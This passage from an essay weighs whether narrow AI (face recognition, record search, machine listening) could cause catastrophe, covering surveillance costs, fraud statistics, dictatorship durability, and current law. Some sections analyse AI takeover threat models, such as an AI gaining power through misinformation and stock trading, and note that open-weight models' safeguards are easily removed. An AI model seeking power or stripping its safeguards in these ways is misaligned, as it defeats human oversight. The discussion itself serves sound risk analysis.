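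Somebody still has to act on the transcripts. If a search flags one hour in a thousand, people have to check 10,000 recordings a day. At half an hour each, that takes 625 people. If one in ten leads to a four-hour visit by two officers, the visits take another 1,000 people. Fewer than 2,000 people on duty could therefore do the listening, checking and visiting that used to need more than a million. But if the search flags one hour in a hundred, the work takes ten times as many people, and the arrests would also require cells, prosecutors and judges.

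Watching people in person takes much more labour. Pei says that around politically sensitive dates, local authorities may assign five people to watch one target. The two main surveillance lists contain 7.3 to 12.7 million people, so assigning five watchers to each would take 36 to 64 million watchers. He thinks the system copes because these lists cover slightly under 1% of the population, and that adding another 1% of the population could overwhelm it.

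Anastasopoulos and Lian argue in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026) that this kind of bottleneck limits what AI can do for any dictatorship. Real opponents are rare, so most alerts would be false, as in a camera search for terrorists. In their example, a program with 99% accuracy that scans a million people for ten real threats also flags about 10,000 innocent people. If officials check every name, they build up a backlog and lose much of the advantage of using a machine. If they act without checking, they punish thousands of innocent people and may create new opponents.

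Their argument is convincing about governments that care whom they punish, or at least fear the anger of those they punish wrongly. False alarms restrain a government only if it has to deal with the consequences. In Xinjiang, officials detained most of the people the platform flagged, so false alarms did little to slow them down. Robodebt reduced the checking officials had to do by making recipients disprove their debts. Some punishments also need hardly any staff. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe how, in 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly stopped bank customers from travelling to a protest by turning their Covid health codes red.

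Software helps a government less when huge numbers of people resist at once. Iran's cameras did not prevent enormous protests in January 2026. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that the regime survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and that more than 30,000 people may have died. That violence did not depend on recognising anyone. Pei expects that if China's preventive surveillance weakens, the party may fall back on harsher methods, so taking surveillance away from a government would not necessarily make it less violent.

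### How much fraud is due to AI?

Fraud ought to be easier to measure, because victims report their losses in money. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, which collects reports of online crime in the United States, counted cases involving AI separately for the first time in its report for 2025. PPC Land reports that there were 22,364 such complaints, with losses of more than $893 million, out of 1,008,597 complaints and $20.877 billion in losses overall.

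So complaints that mention AI make up about 2% of the total and 4% of the money lost. Their average loss was about $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints. But investment scams account for about 70% of the AI-related losses, and they tend to be expensive however the criminals write their messages, so the higher average doesn't mean AI doubles what a fraudster can take. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that investment scam losses came to $8.6 billion, of which $632 million, or about 7%, involved AI.

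The FBI says its count of AI cases may be too low. It probably is, because victims often can't tell that AI was involved, just as most participants in the romance-baiting experiment couldn't. The count could also include cases where AI made little difference, such as a scam that sold shares in an imaginary AI company. Even a perfect count of frauds that used AI would not show how much fraud AI added, since a syndicate with a compound full of trafficked workers could have defrauded many of the same people without it.

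Total losses grew fastest before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. The FBI's annual reports put them at $4.2 billion in 2020, $6.9 billion in 2021, $10.3 billion in 2022, $12.5 billion in 2023 and $16.6 billion in 2024. The yearly increases were 64%, 49%, 21% and 33%, followed by 26% in 2025. Even if AI caused all of the $893 million in losses, the total would have risen by about a fifth in 2025 without it.

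These totals show no sign that AI caused a sudden jump in fraud, but it could still have had a substantial effect. Growth might have slowed further without language models, and the figures also depend on how many victims report their losses. Better policing can hide an increase as well. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* describes an FBI operation that has contacted more than 8,000 people while they were being defrauded through fake cryptocurrency investments. The operation has reportedly reduced losses by more than $500 million since 2024, over half the sum that the FBI linked to AI in 2025.

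### Deployment and the price of capability

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the benefits and risks of AI come mainly from how people deploy it. Narayanan is one of the two researchers who identified people from their Netflix ratings. He and Kapoor expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did, because organisations have to change how they work before they can make much use of it. They think people and institutions can stay in control throughout.

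Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most of these programs rely on statistical methods that are decades old. They conclude that organisations adopt new methods very slowly where mistakes are dangerous, partly because of safety and regulation. They give the example of a hospital program for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It had seemed accurate in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice.

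The same review also supports the claim that narrow systems can do serious harm, since old and simple programs were already making decisions with grave consequences for people. The caution Narayanan and Kapoor describe is strongest when an organisation suffers for its own mistakes. A hospital that misses sepsis may face lawsuits and regulators, but the agencies behind Robodebt and MiDAS collected money from their mistakes for years before any court made them pay.

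The main reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that making a capability cheaper changes who can use it and against how many people. No government could have listened to everyone when that took one listener for every eight people. Once software can do it for a few cents or dollars per person each week, people still make the decision, but many more governments can make it.

Carrozza and colleagues make this argument about the surveillance equipment China exports. China built its system over decades on top of an existing network of officials and neighbourhood committees. A government without such a network can now buy important parts of the system ready-made, and Carrozza and colleagues list those of Myanmar, Sri Lanka, the Philippines and Indonesia among the interested governments. China's own repression may be improving these products. Beraja and colleagues found that firms that won a police contract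 after local unrest produced about 49% more software over the next two years and were about three times as likely to start exporting.

Pei agrees that other governments can import the technology and will gain from it, but he says they cannot import the Chinese Communist Party's hold over jobs, housing committees and promotions. Without that hold, they will struggle to recruit millions of informants, and cameras mostly record what people do in public. If he is right, a government that buys only the equipment could find a known critic on the metro, as the police in Moscow found Nikolay Glukhin, but would learn little about what people say to their friends.

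Cheap transcription weakens Pei's point somewhat, because a government that controls the telephone network can search private conversations that it once needed informants to report. People can respond by saying less on the telephone, but that may be enough for a government that wants them to stop organising.

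## Could such systems cause a catastrophe without general intelligence?

A government that can listen to everyone can do enormous harm, but that harm is far from mass death or a loss of freedom that lasts for generations. The best-developed argument that narrow systems could cause either is that cameras, databases and machine listening could keep a dictator in power long after he would otherwise have fallen.

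### A dictatorship that lasts

The argument has four steps:

1. Dictatorships have depended on the cooperation of many people, who watch, inform, guard and shoot for the ruler and can refuse to.
2. Software that recognises people, searches records and transcribes speech lets a ruler do this work with fewer people.
3. A regime that depends on fewer people is harder to remove.
4. So narrow systems could make oppression last much longer than it has in the past.

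Totalitarian governments try to control the whole of people's lives. In extracts from his work published by Econlib (2005), the economist Bryan Caplan points out that the main ones did not last very long. Hitler's Reich survived for less than 13 years. The Soviet government killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and the Communist Party lost power in 1991. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives. Caplan asks whether these endings were inevitable or lucky. If they were lucky, a later regime could learn from its predecessors and rule indefinitely.

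The claim that dictators need many helpers is the best supported of the four. East Germany and China each recruited about one person in a hundred as an informant. *Secret Leviathan*, Mark Harrison's history of Soviet secrecy, explains that watching people through informants also takes a lot of effort. Officers of the KGB, the Soviet secret police, taught informants in Lithuania to win their targets' trust. But everyone knew there were informants about, so people learned to distrust strangers, especially friendly ones. This made secret surveillance harder, whereas a program that transcribes telephone calls doesn't need to win anyone's trust.

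Still, a ruler may need fewer helpers than the history suggests. Caplan (2008), in *The totalitarian threat*, writes that totalitarian governments killed over 100 million civilians, but that only a small fraction of the brutality was necessary to retain power. Most of it served to turn ordinary, self-interested people into willing servants of the state. A dictator who only wants to stay in office doesn't need to do that, with or without software.

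In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which software reduces the number of people needed to watch a population. Everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones round their neck. Software interprets the recordings as they arrive and sends anything suspicious to an official, who can question the wearer or send a drone or a police unit. Bostrom calculates that at $140 per person per year, watching the entire world would cost less than 1% of the world's income.

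If the software flagged one wearer in a thousand each day and an official spent ten minutes on each case, watching eight billion people would take about 167,000 officials working eight-hour days. Each official would cover about 48,000 people, whereas the Stasi had one full-time officer per fewer than 200 people. The flagging rate is a guess, and working out from a video what someone is up to probably takes a more general model than matching a face. But the example makes it plausible that machines could do nearly all the watching.

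Narrow systems would still leave much of a dictator's other work to people. Bostrom's system still has inspectors and police, and any real one would also need prison guards and people to repair the cameras. A crowd in the capital threatens a ruler most when his soldiers won't fire on it, and a face matcher can't replace those soldiers. Narrow systems therefore reduce a ruler's need for informers far more than his need for an army.

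Needing fewer people probably doesn't make a regime much harder to remove, either. A regime that relies on 200 engineers has fewer people who might refuse an order than one that relies on 200,000 informers, but each engineer who refuses can do far more damage. Dictatorships have also often fallen for reasons that had little to do with informers. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, published by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, attributes the fall of past regimes to outside enemies, resistance at home and the problem of succession. Nazi Germany, Fascist Italy and imperial Japan all lost wars, as did Cambodia's Khmer Rouge, which better cameras would not have saved from the Vietnamese army.

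Caplan considers succession the key to how long a regime lasts. Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary Part 6* quotes a reader's summary of his view that Soviet communism collapsed because the rulers after Stalin, ending with Gorbachev, lost their nerve. By this account, successors as ruthless as the founders could have kept power far longer. Caplan adds that if a totalitarian state with free neighbours lets its future leaders learn from abroad, they may lose faith in the system, but if it doesn't, the country falls behind its rivals.

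Surveillance does little to solve this problem, because a new ruler who inherits the cameras can switch them off. At most, a dictator could have software search his possible heirs' messages for signs of doubt, but an ambitious heir would soon learn to hide his doubts. 80,000 Hours proposes a more complete solution, in which a dictator gives an advanced AI control of the army and police and instructs it to pursue his aims after he dies. That might work, but an AI that can govern a country is not a narrow system.

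### How much longer could it last?

Narrow surveillance mainly helps a ruler against resistance at home, so its effect on how long he lasts depends on the other dangers he faces. Suppose that each year a dictatorship has a 1% chance of losing a war, a 1% chance of falling to a revolt and a 1% chance of ending because a successor changes course. The total risk is about 3% a year, and the chance of lasting *n* years is

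(1 − 0.03)^*n*

The chance of lasting 75 years is then about 10%. If surveillance made revolt impossible and changed nothing else, the annual risk would fall to 2% and the chance of lasting 75 years would rise to about 22%. The chance of lasting a thousand years would still be less than one in a hundred million. To have an even chance of lasting that long, the regime would have to cut its total annual risk to about 0.07%, which means almost eliminating the risks from war and reform as well.

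These percentages are invented, and real risks affect one another. For instance, a ruler who no longer fears revolt has less reason to reform, so surveillance could also reduce the risk from succession. But the percentages still show why the length of time matters so much, since removing one danger can greatly improve a regime's chance of outliving its subjects while hardly affecting its chance of lasting a millennium.

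Estimates of the risk mostly concern long-lasting totalitarian rule. In Econlib (2008), Caplan gives a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last at least a thousand years. He admits this involves guesswork. 80,000 Hours puts the chance of stable totalitarianism below 1%, using what it calls a highly simplified calculation. Neither estimate isolates the contribution of narrow AI, and both concern a regime that would have to dominate much or all of the world.

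A catastrophe in one country requires much less. The Kim family had ruled North Korea for 76 years when 80,000 Hours wrote its article, and it established its rule long before face recognition was useful. So oppression can last for generations without AI. But narrow systems could help more rulers achieve this, including those who lack North Korea's isolation or its network of loyal officials.

Bostrom designed the panopticon as a defence, because he thinks someone may one day discover a technology that makes mass murder so easy that only constant surveillance could prevent it. But he acknowledges that the same surveillance could help despots protect themselves from rebellion, and that if a harmful ideology captured a world government, political progress might end, because no other country would be left to try anything better. Caplan's dilemma would also disappear, because future leaders would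 have no free neighbours to learn from. Cameras and databases would not create a world government, but if one existed, the thousand-year version of the argument would be much stronger.

### Small harms that add up

A catastrophe might also develop without anyone planning it. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts a sudden disaster caused by a superintelligent machine with "accumulative" risk. In the accumulative case, many smaller disruptions weaken a society's ability to recover, until an event it would once have survived causes a permanent collapse.

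Her example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, faked videos and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate almost impossible, and surveillance has discouraged people from speaking freely. Criminals have built networks of hijacked household devices. Then a cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Already unstable financial markets collapse, and people who no longer believe official announcements riot instead of cooperating. Governments preoccupied with crises at home can't coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

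Much of this scenario involves AI assistants and agents with broad abilities, so it is not a direct case of harm from narrow systems. Kasirzadeh says her argument would also apply to narrower systems with extreme and uncontrollable capabilities in one field. Such systems could carry out the scenario's surveillance and high-speed trading, but probably not its personalised propaganda, since writing that requires a great deal of knowledge about people and politics.

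She compares the process to climate change, in which emissions that each seem minor add up to a significant total. Greenhouse gases add up because they all enter the same atmosphere, but it is less obvious how a wrongful arrest in North Dakota adds to a false debt in Australia. For these harms to accumulate, they have to damage something in common, most likely people's trust in the institutions that are supposed to correct mistakes.

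Even harms that do add up need not lead to collapse, because societies also repair damage. A simple model is

damage next year = (1 − *r*) × damage this year + *h*

where *h* is the new harm each year and *r* is the share of existing damage that institutions repair. Over time, the damage settles at *h*/*r*. With five units of new harm a year and a repair rate of 25%, it settles at 20 units. If the repair rate falls to 5%, it heads for 100 units, although each year's harm is no worse than before. A society that could withstand only 50 units would survive in the first case and fail in the second.

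Kasirzadeh's argument therefore depends on her claim that damage from AI also weakens the capacity to repair it. The welfare scandals provide mixed evidence. Repair was very slow in Australia, but courts and a public inquiry did correct Robodebt, so those institutions still worked after the harm, even if they had worked badly during it.

Civilisations have also collapsed without humanity dying out or losing the ability to recover. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and gives the example of Covid-19, which began in one region and disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread quickly, but economies recovered from it, so it gives little reason to think the damage would be permanent.

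Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that each step from an initial failure to a permanent outcome needs its own evidence. They outline six steps, including the spread of the harm, failed attempts to stop it and failure to recover afterwards. They assign no probabilities, but if each step had an even chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence would have a 1 in 64 chance of occurring. Overwhelming evidence for the first step, such as a long list of wrongful arrests, would raise that to only about 1 in 32.

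Researchers could test the accumulative argument by measuring how long institutions take to recover from comparable failures, and whether failures in one sector make failures in others more likely. If recovery became slower where agencies relied more heavily on AI, and failures did spread between sectors, that would support Kasirzadeh's argument, provided researchers could rule out other causes such as war or recession. Evidence that institutions kept recovering as quickly and failures stayed local, even as the use of AI grew, would count against it.

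Such a test would need a threshold fixed in advance. Kasirzadeh leaves open where the critical thresholds lie and what the early warning signs would be, and she proposes computer simulations to find out. Until someone sets a threshold, supporters of the argument can interpret any quiet decade as a time when damage was building up unseen. The argument is worth investigating, but nobody has yet shown that narrow systems are pushing any society towards collapse.

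### Weapons that choose whom to kill

A weapon that recognised people could be programmed to kill only those on a list. Someone who controlled enough of these weapons could kill every member of a political party, profession or ethnic group. Paper registers have already helped governments find people to murder, but the police or soldiers who used them still had to go to each address.

By 2026 the parts of a weapon that could recognise its victim and attack unaided existed, but in separate systems. The Harop drone chose its own targets, but it did so by looking for radar signals. London's cameras picked out wanted people. Israeli software reportedly tracked suspected militants to their homes in Gaza, but officers approved the strikes and the air force carried them out.

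Russell fears scalable weapons, meaning large numbers of cheap drones that could carry out an entire attack on their own. In this literature, such drones remain a proposal. 80,000 Hours warns that autonomous weapons could give one person control of an entire army. Bostrom includes vast swarms of killer drones among the inventions that might give an advantage to whichever country struck first.

Recognition errors would matter a great deal to an attacker who wanted to be selective, but might not matter to one who wanted to terrorise a whole population. Suppose that drones search a city of a million people for 10,000 on a list, comparing each face with all 10,000. With a false match rate of one in four billion, about what the best software achieved on good photographs, they would wrongly match two or three people. With a rate of one in a million, they would wrongly match nearly 10,000, about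 as many as were on the list. A drone's camera would often see faces from above, in motion and in poor light, so the lower rate is unlikely to apply.

Mass killing does not require software that identifies individuals. The Khmer Rouge murdered about a quarter of Cambodia's population in four years without it. A government willing to kill on that scale can starve a region or shell a city, and choosing victims individually would tend to reduce the number of deaths. The particular danger of weapons that select people by identity is that a ruler could kill his opponents and keep the rest of the population working for him.

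Such weapons would also strengthen the argument about dictatorship at its weakest point, because armed drones, unlike soldiers, cannot refuse to shoot. If they became cheap and reliable enough to police a country, a ruler would need far fewer people both to watch the population and to enforce his decisions. He would still need people to build, charge and repair the drones, but they would not have to see the victims.

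Narrow systems could more easily contribute to mass death through biology and chemistry, because the danger there lies in what the software can help somebody learn. Kasirzadeh cites 2022 research in which the company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals investigated whether drug-discovery AI could design harmful compounds similar to the nerve agent VX. Someone would still have to make and release such a compound. But Bostrom points out that a single malicious use of a sufficiently powerful biological technology could cause a pandemic that killed billions, and an infectious disease spreads without further help from the attacker. Systems that recognise people or translate languages have no equivalent, because a police force using them still has to arrest each victim. Evidence about dangerous knowledge in biology therefore does not establish that watching people or writing to them can kill on the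 same scale.

### The case that catastrophe requires general intelligence

A narrow system's obvious weakness is that it cannot invent a response to something outside its task. People can defeat a face matcher with a mask, just as researchers beat the Go program KataGo with moves that would not have fooled an amateur. A resistance movement needs to find only one such trick and can then share it. A machine with general intelligence might notice the masks and start recognising people by their walk or their friends instead.

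Narrow systems sometimes produce surprising results. Krakovna (2015), in *Risks From General Artificial Intelligence Without an Intelligence Explosion*, describes a program that was supposed to design an oscillator, a circuit that generates a repeating signal. Instead, it produced a makeshift radio that picked up the required signal from nearby computers. The program could not use this ingenious solution for anything except the oscillator. Krakovna expects unintended results from general AI to be far worse.

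This objection is strong against a narrow system acting alone, but much weaker when the system has an operator who supplies the general intelligence. If protesters wear masks, a government can ban masks or buy software that recognises how people walk. The government may adapt slowly, but so may the people it is watching, and it usually has more money than they do and can put them in prison.

Dependence on people is a more serious obstacle to catastrophe. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argue in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* that even a superintelligent AI would rely on people for electricity, chips and cables. Replacing them would require an automated economy that does not exist, and each step towards one would give people a chance to intervene. The argument is stronger for a database or a camera network, which cannot persuade its engineers to stay. If the operators leave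 or a new government dismisses them, the system soon stops being useful.

An AI that seized power for itself would have to do many different things well. Transformer's essay on dangerous narrow AI concedes that losing control altogether would take general intelligence. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, say the argument for an AI takeover relies only on systems that are highly capable at various tasks useful for gaining power, not on a single, unified general intelligence. Their examples include running sophisticated misinformation campaigns, developing military technology and making money on the stock market.

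That leaves open the possibility that a collection of specialised programs could be dangerous, but a human operator or other software would have to decide what to use it for. Software in that role would have to choose between lying, buying and fighting as circumstances change, which is close to the broad planning ability that narrow systems lack. Bales and colleagues also suggest that many copies of a capable AI could gain power by cooperating, but more copies of a face matcher would only match more faces.

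People could, however, give a limited system power that it could not have taken on its own. Bales and colleagues mention that armed forces might give AI control of drones because it is useful. The most alarming case is control of a nuclear arsenal. Richards and colleagues think accidental mass death is more likely to come from flawed and fairly unintelligent AI than from superintelligence. They compare such a system to the doomsday machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, which simply set off bombs under programmed conditions.

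A narrow program like that could cause a catastrophe without anyone deciding to start a war. But somebody would have to connect it to the weapons, and nearly all of its destructive power would come from the warheads. It would also have to recognise incoming missiles, which is a different task from recognising people, searching their records or speaking their languages. The example proves that a catastrophe doesn't require general intelligence, but we can learn very little from it about the three capabilities considered here.

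### What ordinary correction can and cannot do

Societies have practice in managing many of the remaining dangers. If a single program ran a country's electricity grid, a bug could cause a disaster, but engineers and regulators can foresee that risk and have strong reasons to build in backups. If software made social media as addictive as heroin, many people would suffer, but most would probably learn to avoid it, as most people avoid heroin, and they could also use programs that block it. If somebody used AI to manipulate politicians individually, the victims would have the power to ban it.

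These examples are a good reason to doubt that every new harm from narrow AI will grow into a catastrophe. But in each case, the people harmed can find out what is happening, and they or their representatives can act on it. Even with independent courts, that took Robodebt's victims years.

A dictatorship is worse in both respects. It uses a surveillance system to silence the people who might correct it, and the ruler regards their arrest as a success. Outside pressure or a ruler's change of heart can still end the oppression. Britain abolished its slave trade at great expense, although the enslaved people had little power to force it to. But citizens can do much less to bring about such a change when they can be detained for organising a petition.

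Ordinary correction therefore works fairly well against accidents but poorly against deliberate oppression, so the case that narrow systems could cause a catastrophe is much stronger when someone uses them to do harm. A government that already has a loyal army could plausibly use recognition, record search and machine listening to help take away a whole society's freedom for generations. Xinjiang is the closest example, but the evidence covers only a few years, so it does not show that these systems can make oppression last that long. They could also help a government find victims for mass killing, but it would still need soldiers or weapons to kill them.

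A system that can only recognise faces, match records or translate messages has no plausible way to cause a catastrophe without an operator, unless people have connected it to weapons that can. Even then, it could not keep control of a society, because faces, addresses and slang change, and somebody has to keep the pictures, records and language software up to date. Oppression that relies on narrow systems can last for as long as each generation of rulers finds people willing to do that work, which could be many decades, but the systems themselves would not make the next generation willing.

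## Do current laws and safeguards reach narrow systems?

Narrow systems do harm through the people who run them, so a law can regulate the software, the people or both. The newest AI safety laws mostly regulate the software, and only the most powerful models. They don't cover a program that matches faces or compares tax records, however much damage its operator does with it. Older privacy and human rights laws do, because they regulate the use of personal information. But those laws have large exceptions and are hard to enforce against a company abroad.

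### Laws that measure the model

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has special rules for general-purpose models, meaning models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", which a model is presumed to have if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A face matcher is not a general-purpose model because it has only one task, and its training takes far fewer operations than the threshold. If a developer trains one on 20 million photographs, uses each photograph 20 times, and needs 70 billion operations each time, the total is 2.8 × 10^19 operations. The threshold is more than 350,000 times higher.

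California's law on the most advanced models, in force since January 2026, has a threshold ten times higher still, at 10^26 operations. Its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, who must publish how they assess catastrophic risk. A single incident counts as catastrophic only if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. Wrongful arrests would not qualify, however many there were, because each is a separate incident. Robodebt would not qualify either, because its unlawful claims were spread over hundreds of thousands of separate debts. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses nearly the same test as California's.

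These thresholds suit their purpose. Legislators were worried about models that could escape control or help somebody make a weapon, and did not want to burden every small software company. But the harm in Fargo and Xinjiang had little to do with how much computing power went into the software.

Lowering the thresholds would not reach the language systems already in circulation, either. The Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors, estimates that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026). It adds that their safeguards are relatively easy to remove and that nobody can undo a release. An agency that only wants to transcribe telephone calls doesn't need this year's best model. It could use Whisper, a transcription model that OpenAI made free to download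 in 2022.

### Laws that follow the use

Illinois's 2008 Biometric Information Privacy Act requires private companies to get written consent before scanning someone's face. People can sue for $1,000 if a company broke the law negligently, or $5,000 if it did so recklessly or on purpose. The law applies no matter how simple or advanced the face matcher is. It exempts government agencies, so it doesn't protect people from face scans by the police.

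The EU's AI Act also regulates some systems by what they are for. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned building or expanding a face recognition database through untargeted scraping, which means copying images of faces in bulk from the internet or security camera footage.

The same article bans police from using live face recognition in public places, with three exceptions. They may use it to find missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to prevent a terrorist attack or a specific and imminent threat to life, and to find suspects in certain serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. A country must pass its own law before its police can use any of these exceptions, and a judge or independent authority must authorise each use. None of the exceptions seems to cover the London police's checks on registered sex offenders, so using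 live face recognition for those checks would probably be illegal in the EU.

The ban does not cover police who search recorded footage after an event. In TechRadar's *The end of anonymous protest*, Chloé Berthélémy of the digital rights network EDRi calls the difference between live and later matching "largely a procedural distinction". That is true for a protester such as Nikolay Glukhin, who would have been no better off if the Moscow police had used only the pictures of him on Telegram. The difference matters more to everyone else, because live cameras check every passer-by, while a later search can start from a picture of one suspect.

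TechRadar also reports that the Hungarian authorities used biometric scanning to monitor the 2025 Budapest Pride march. If they did this live, it is hard to see which exception could apply, since marching is not a serious crime. If they worked from recordings, Article 5 would not have prohibited it. Matt Mahmoudi of Amnesty International objects to the Act's broad exemptions for national security. The Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not have covered Lavender even if an EU country had built it.

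Face searches of recorded footage fall into the Act's "high-risk" category, along with systems that help decide who gets public benefits. Operators of high-risk systems must keep logs and have competent people oversee them. Before anyone acts on a face match, two people must separately confirm it, although a country can waive this for its police. A rule like this might have helped Angela Lipps, but it offers less protection than it seems to. If each reviewer wrongly accepts half of all lookalikes and their mistakes are independent, both will accept a quarter of them. Because the reviewers look at the same pictures, they would probably make some of the same mistakes and accept more than a quarter. The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect the month before postponed them to December 2027.

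Systems like Robodebt might escape the Act. Its recitals, which explain how to interpret it, exclude software that only carries out rules written entirely by people, and dividing a yearly income by 26 is such a rule. Europe's data protection law fills some of this gap by giving people a right not to be subject to decisions with serious effects made by a computer alone, whether or not it uses AI. But a country can authorise such decisions by law if it provides suitable safeguards. An agency can also put a person in the process, as Robodebt's managers did in 2017 while keeping the averaging. A person who merely approves the computer's output is not supposed to count, but someone would have to prove that this was happening.

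### Penalties against Clearview AI

Clearview AI built its database by copying billions of pictures from the web. France, Italy and Greece each fined it €20 million in 2022. France fined it another €5.2 million in 2023 for not complying with France's first order, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. The company has no office in the EU and says EU law does not apply to it. In October 2025 the privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview in Austria, arguing that European authorities had found no way to enforce their fines and bans.

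In Britain, the courts are still deciding whether the regulator had any power over Clearview. Biometric Update's *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* reports that the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, fined the company £7.5 million in 2022 and ordered it to stop collecting UK residents' data and delete what it had. A tribunal ruled in 2023 that UK law did not apply, and a higher tribunal reversed that ruling in 2025. Crane (2026), in *Six members of 11KBW in the Court of Appeal*, notes that the current appeal concerns the territorial scope of data protection law.

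Clearview argues that the law covers foreign companies only if they monitor people's behaviour themselves, and that collecting and organising pictures is not monitoring. The regulator points to Clearview's advertising, which offered intelligence about "human activities and behavioral trends". Clearview's lawyer said that 190 of its 236 clients are police, federal investigators or military bodies, and that the rest work in law enforcement or national security. Privacy International, a campaign group, replied that serving foreign police gives a company no exemption (Rijo, 2026, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*). The hearing was due to run from 19 to 21 October 2026, more than four years after the fine.

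The order to delete data threatens Clearview more than the fine does, because the company would have nothing to sell without its pictures. Clearview claims in its court filings that complying would put it out of business. It may be exaggerating to impress the judges, but removing only British residents would be difficult because a face doesn't show which country a person lives in.

Illinois has had more success, because Clearview cannot claim that American courts lack jurisdiction over it. In 2022 the company settled a lawsuit brought by the ACLU under the state's biometric privacy law, agreeing not to sell access to its database to most private businesses nationwide. In March 2025 a judge approved the settlement of a separate class action. It gave the people whose faces Clearview had collected a 23% stake in the company, then worth about $52 million, because Clearview could not afford a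 large cash payment. Their payout will therefore be larger if the business does well. Neither settlement stops Clearview from selling to police forces across the country.

California has tried to make it easier for people to delete the personal details that data brokers sell. Since January 2026, residents have been able to send one deletion request to every registered broker through a state website. Since August, brokers have had to collect these requests at least every 45 days, and they face a fine of $200 per request for each day they fail to delete the data. A broker that ignored 10,000 requests for 30 days would owe $60 million.

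The system is much better than writing to hundreds of companies, but it does not cover information from public records, so someone like Vance Boelter could still look up a home address in a property register. A broker that hides its ownership through shell companies abroad, as Atlas says Radaris did, may also fail to register. California can fine an unregistered broker, but it first has to find out who owns the business.

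### The challenge to London's cameras

Britain has no specific statute on police face recognition, so opponents have mostly relied on human rights law. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used live face recognition unlawfully, because its policy left officers too free to decide whom to look for and where. In 2026 Shaun Thompson, the community worker whom officers held near London Bridge, and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, made a similar argument against the Metropolitan Police. According to the High Court of Justice's official summary of the judgment, *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026), the software had matched Thompson to a picture of his brother, who was on the watchlist.

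The claimants accepted that police have the power to use the technology, but argued that the Met's September 2024 policy gave individual officers too much discretion. The European Convention on Human Rights allows officials to restrict privacy, free expression or peaceful assembly only under rules that are clear enough for people to foresee how they will work and that prevent arbitrary decisions.

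Two judges unanimously dismissed the claim on 21 April 2026. They pointed out that the policy allows cameras in only three situations: at hotspots for crime or missing people, to protect major events and important sites, and where intelligence suggests that a wanted person is likely to be. It also restricts who can go on a watchlist and requires senior officers to authorise each operation, after assessing whether it is proportionate and whether it might discourage people from protesting. The claimants objected that police could use "operational experience" to decide what counts as a crime hotspot. The judges replied that this meant the whole force's evidence and experience, used alongside crime data, not one officer's hunch.

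The judges refused to consider expert reports on how much of London the policy would let the police cover, because they thought the reports would not help them decide whether the policy was lawful. Big Brother Watch's *The fight against facial recognition isn't over* claims the reports showed that the police could use the cameras across the vast majority of the city. Even if that is true, the policy could pass the test the court applied, because a rule that allowed cameras on every street could still be clear and leave officers no room for arbitrary decisions.

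The claimants did not raise the question of whether so much scanning is proportionate. Page (2026) argues in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that the narrow challenge left significant questions unanswered. Proportionality could matter more outside London. Police in Hampshire and the Isle of Wight scanned 406,001 faces over a year and recorded 26 arrests, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition rollout widens as police oversight rules take shape*. That is about 15,600 faces per arrest, nearly five times as many as in London.

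According to Computer Weekly's *UK High Court dismisses facial-recognition judicial review case*, the judges also said they had heard "no developed or meaningful challenge on discrimination grounds", but that one with proper evidence might succeed. So no court has yet decided whether it matters legally that most of the people London's cameras wrongly flagged in a year were black.

In a statement published in Big Brother Watch's *Responding to today’s judgment*, Thompson said he would appeal. The group began raising money for the appeal. The case had already had some effect. After it began, the Met reviewed its policy and stopped putting some broad categories of people on watchlists, such as victims and the associates of people already listed. It also paid Thompson a settlement.

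The judgment covers only live cameras. In January 2026 police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer in Southampton, after a search of stored pictures wrongly linked him to a burglary suspect in Milton Keynes. Officers had compared the faces themselves before arresting him, and he spent nearly ten hours in custody. Thames Valley Police acknowledged in writing that bias in the software might have contributed. In August the ICO published audits of five police forces. It found that the forces followed data protection law better with live cameras than with searches of stored pictures, and it made 107 recommendations.

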